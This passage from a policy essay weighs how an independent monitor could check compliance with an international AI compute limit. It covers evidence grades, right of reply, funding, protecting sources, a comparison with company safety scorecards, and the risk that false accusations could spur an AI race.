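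The treaty might also forbid governments from helping others break the limit. A country that rents computing power to foreign developers would then be in much the same position as Kazakhstan, which leases a missile range to Russia. The monitor could ask whether the host government knows who is using the chips, and whether it tries to find out.

The monitor should grade the evidence for each finding. Four grades would probably be enough, and several cases from Chinese AI development show how they might apply to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

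| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An admission, or two kinds of evidence with separate origins | Huawei has a large AI data centre at Horinger |
| Probable | One strong kind of evidence, or several weaker kinds that agree | The site could exceed the limit in 100 days if all its chips trained one model |
| Reported | A claim the monitor cannot check | DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab |
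| Not assessable | No useful evidence | Anyone at Horinger has trained a model above the limit |

Only confirmed and probable findings should count towards a "not compatible" label. The criteria should be public, so that a government can see why the monitor accepted one accusation and not another. Outsiders can't see this in the Cluster Munition Monitor's treatment of Israel.

#### Replies and corrections

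The monitor should show a government or company any finding about it before publication and give it a fixed time to answer. States Parties to the mine treaty get 28 days, but that is more than a quarter of a 100-day training run, so two weeks would suit an urgent finding better. The monitor should publish the reply beside the finding but should not give the accused a veto. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review, and although it made no redactions, readers would trust the review more if the company had never had that power.

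The monitor should publish urgent findings as soon as they are ready and correct mistakes in a yearly edition. It could also measure its accuracy. A separate team could choose some known data centres and some empty industrial sites, then count how many the analysts classify correctly without seeing the usual announcements. This would replace the invented 60% and 5% with measured rates, though only for sites that nobody had tried to conceal.

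#### Money and access

The Landmine Monitor takes money from governments that it also assesses. This would be riskier for an AI monitor, because the countries with the most to spend are also the main rivals. The Chinese and American governments could each easily dismiss a monitor that relied on the other's money. Foundations and smaller states would be better donors, with a published limit on how much any one of them could give.

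A monitor should not accept any donations from AI companies, but it can also come to depend on them for access. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. METR needs this for its research, and the companies could withdraw it. A monitor that used only public evidence would know less, but it could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access.

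#### People who supply information

An engineer who described a secret training run could go to prison in some countries. The monitor could not offer immunity or asylum, so it should not encourage anyone to take documents. It should collect as few identifying details as possible, store them separately from the research files, and hold back a finding if publishing it would point to one person. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and don't make disclosures public. A monitor's purpose is to publish, so for some tips it should look for the same fact in another source and say nothing until it finds one. The monitor should also leave out technical details that would help other developers build a more dangerous model.

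### How company scorecards compare

Researchers already grade AI companies. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

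| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more open, but the index also rewards openness directly. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the experts can hardly give credit for precautions they don't know about. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

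A monitor of states would face a worse version of the same problem. Outsiders can at least test the models that the silent Chinese companies publish, but a secret state laboratory would not appear in the index at all. An F for DeepSeek also does not show whether China's government is keeping within a limit on compute.

The scorecard seems to get companies to disclose more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented five companies' participation in the survey as a first. But companies can also stop participating, and by July 2026 xAI had failed to submit answers for the first time since the first edition. The scorecard has had less visible effect on harder decisions. The edition for which xAI submitted no answers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if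 their models approached certain dangers. The mine reports have a similar record, having got governments to correct declarations more often than to give up weapons they want.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. This kind of access can reveal things that satellites cannot, but it depends on an invitation, so it is a poor model for monitoring a government that has refused to join a treaty.

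### What inspectors could add

Proposals for AI treaties generally assume that governments will let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. To check what the chips do, inspectors could compare the owner's log of computing jobs with the total the chips could have performed, and re-run samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that a site could serve customers but not easily join a large training run. Most of these techniques need years of development, and all need some cooperation from the inspected country.

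Baker and colleagues divide the job into four parts, and an outside monitor could do rather little of it.

| What a verifier has to establish | What an outside monitor could do |
|---|---|
| Developers trained their declared models in the way they claim | Spot some inconsistencies |
| Declared models meet the required standards | Test the models that are publicly available |
| Owners have accounted for all the computing at known data centres | Estimate the total, but not its use |
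| Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Find some of the larger ones |

Inspections, including those in the 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, don't work on a government that doesn't join. To encourage countries to join, Belfield proposes an international agency that would inspect data centres and certify national rules. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for countries that depend on imports, but a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own chips, though its output is still small compared with Nvidia's.

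An outside monitor would help such an agency. It could look for chips reaching countries that were not supposed to have them and suggest which members' exports or data centres the agency should inspect, but it could not itself certify a country.

### Would it help, or make things worse?

The best argument for an independent monitor is that the alternative is often worse. If a government won't admit inspectors, other governments will rely on their intelligence agencies. The public can't check those agencies' claims, and the governments they work for may want to justify their own AI programmes. A monitor that published its calculations would give rivals the same numbers to argue about. It could also correct exaggerated fears. For example, Epoch found that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site, which gives American officials a reason to worry less about that project.

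The same finding could make Chinese officials worry more and build faster. A false accusation might be more dangerous. In the worked example, 45 of the 105 reports were wrong. A false report of mine-laying mainly harms the accused government's reputation, but a false report of a secret AI project could persuade a rival to abandon its own limits. A correction six months later would not undo the training the rival had done by then. There is little direct evidence on whether public monitoring would worsen rivalry in AI, but the danger is plausible enough to affect how a monitor should work.

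The other main objection is that a monitor could give false assurance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company, and that presenting it as a check could help Anthropic avoid real oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding outside evaluators like METR in AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges is right that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor as a company can dismiss an evaluator, but the criticism is harsh on METR, which has published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. A monitor of states would be more independent than an embedded evaluator because it would have no access for a state to withdraw. But it would also know less, so its favorable grades would deserve less trust.

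Cotra objects more generally that people are discussing how to verify safety before anyone knows how to measure it. This is a strong reason not to grade countries on how safe their models are. The objection applies much less to counting chips and data centres, where the methods are rough but the thing to measure is clear.

Baker and colleagues add that verification can do harm by exposing sensitive information and concentrating power in whoever runs it. A monitor using public evidence would pose less of this risk than an inspectorate, but it would still pose some. For example, a well-documented map of a country's AI industry would be useful to saboteurs as well as diplomats.

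The monitor could make fewer false accusations by demanding more evidence before it publishes, but it would then miss more real sites. Suppose the initial probability of an undisclosed site is 10%, and stricter rules cut the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and its chance of detecting a real site from 60% to 40%. A report would then raise the probability of a site to 82% instead of 57%, while the absence of a report would lower it only to 6.3%. The stricter rules are probably better if an accusation might start a race, provided nobody treats the absence of a report as proof that there is no site.
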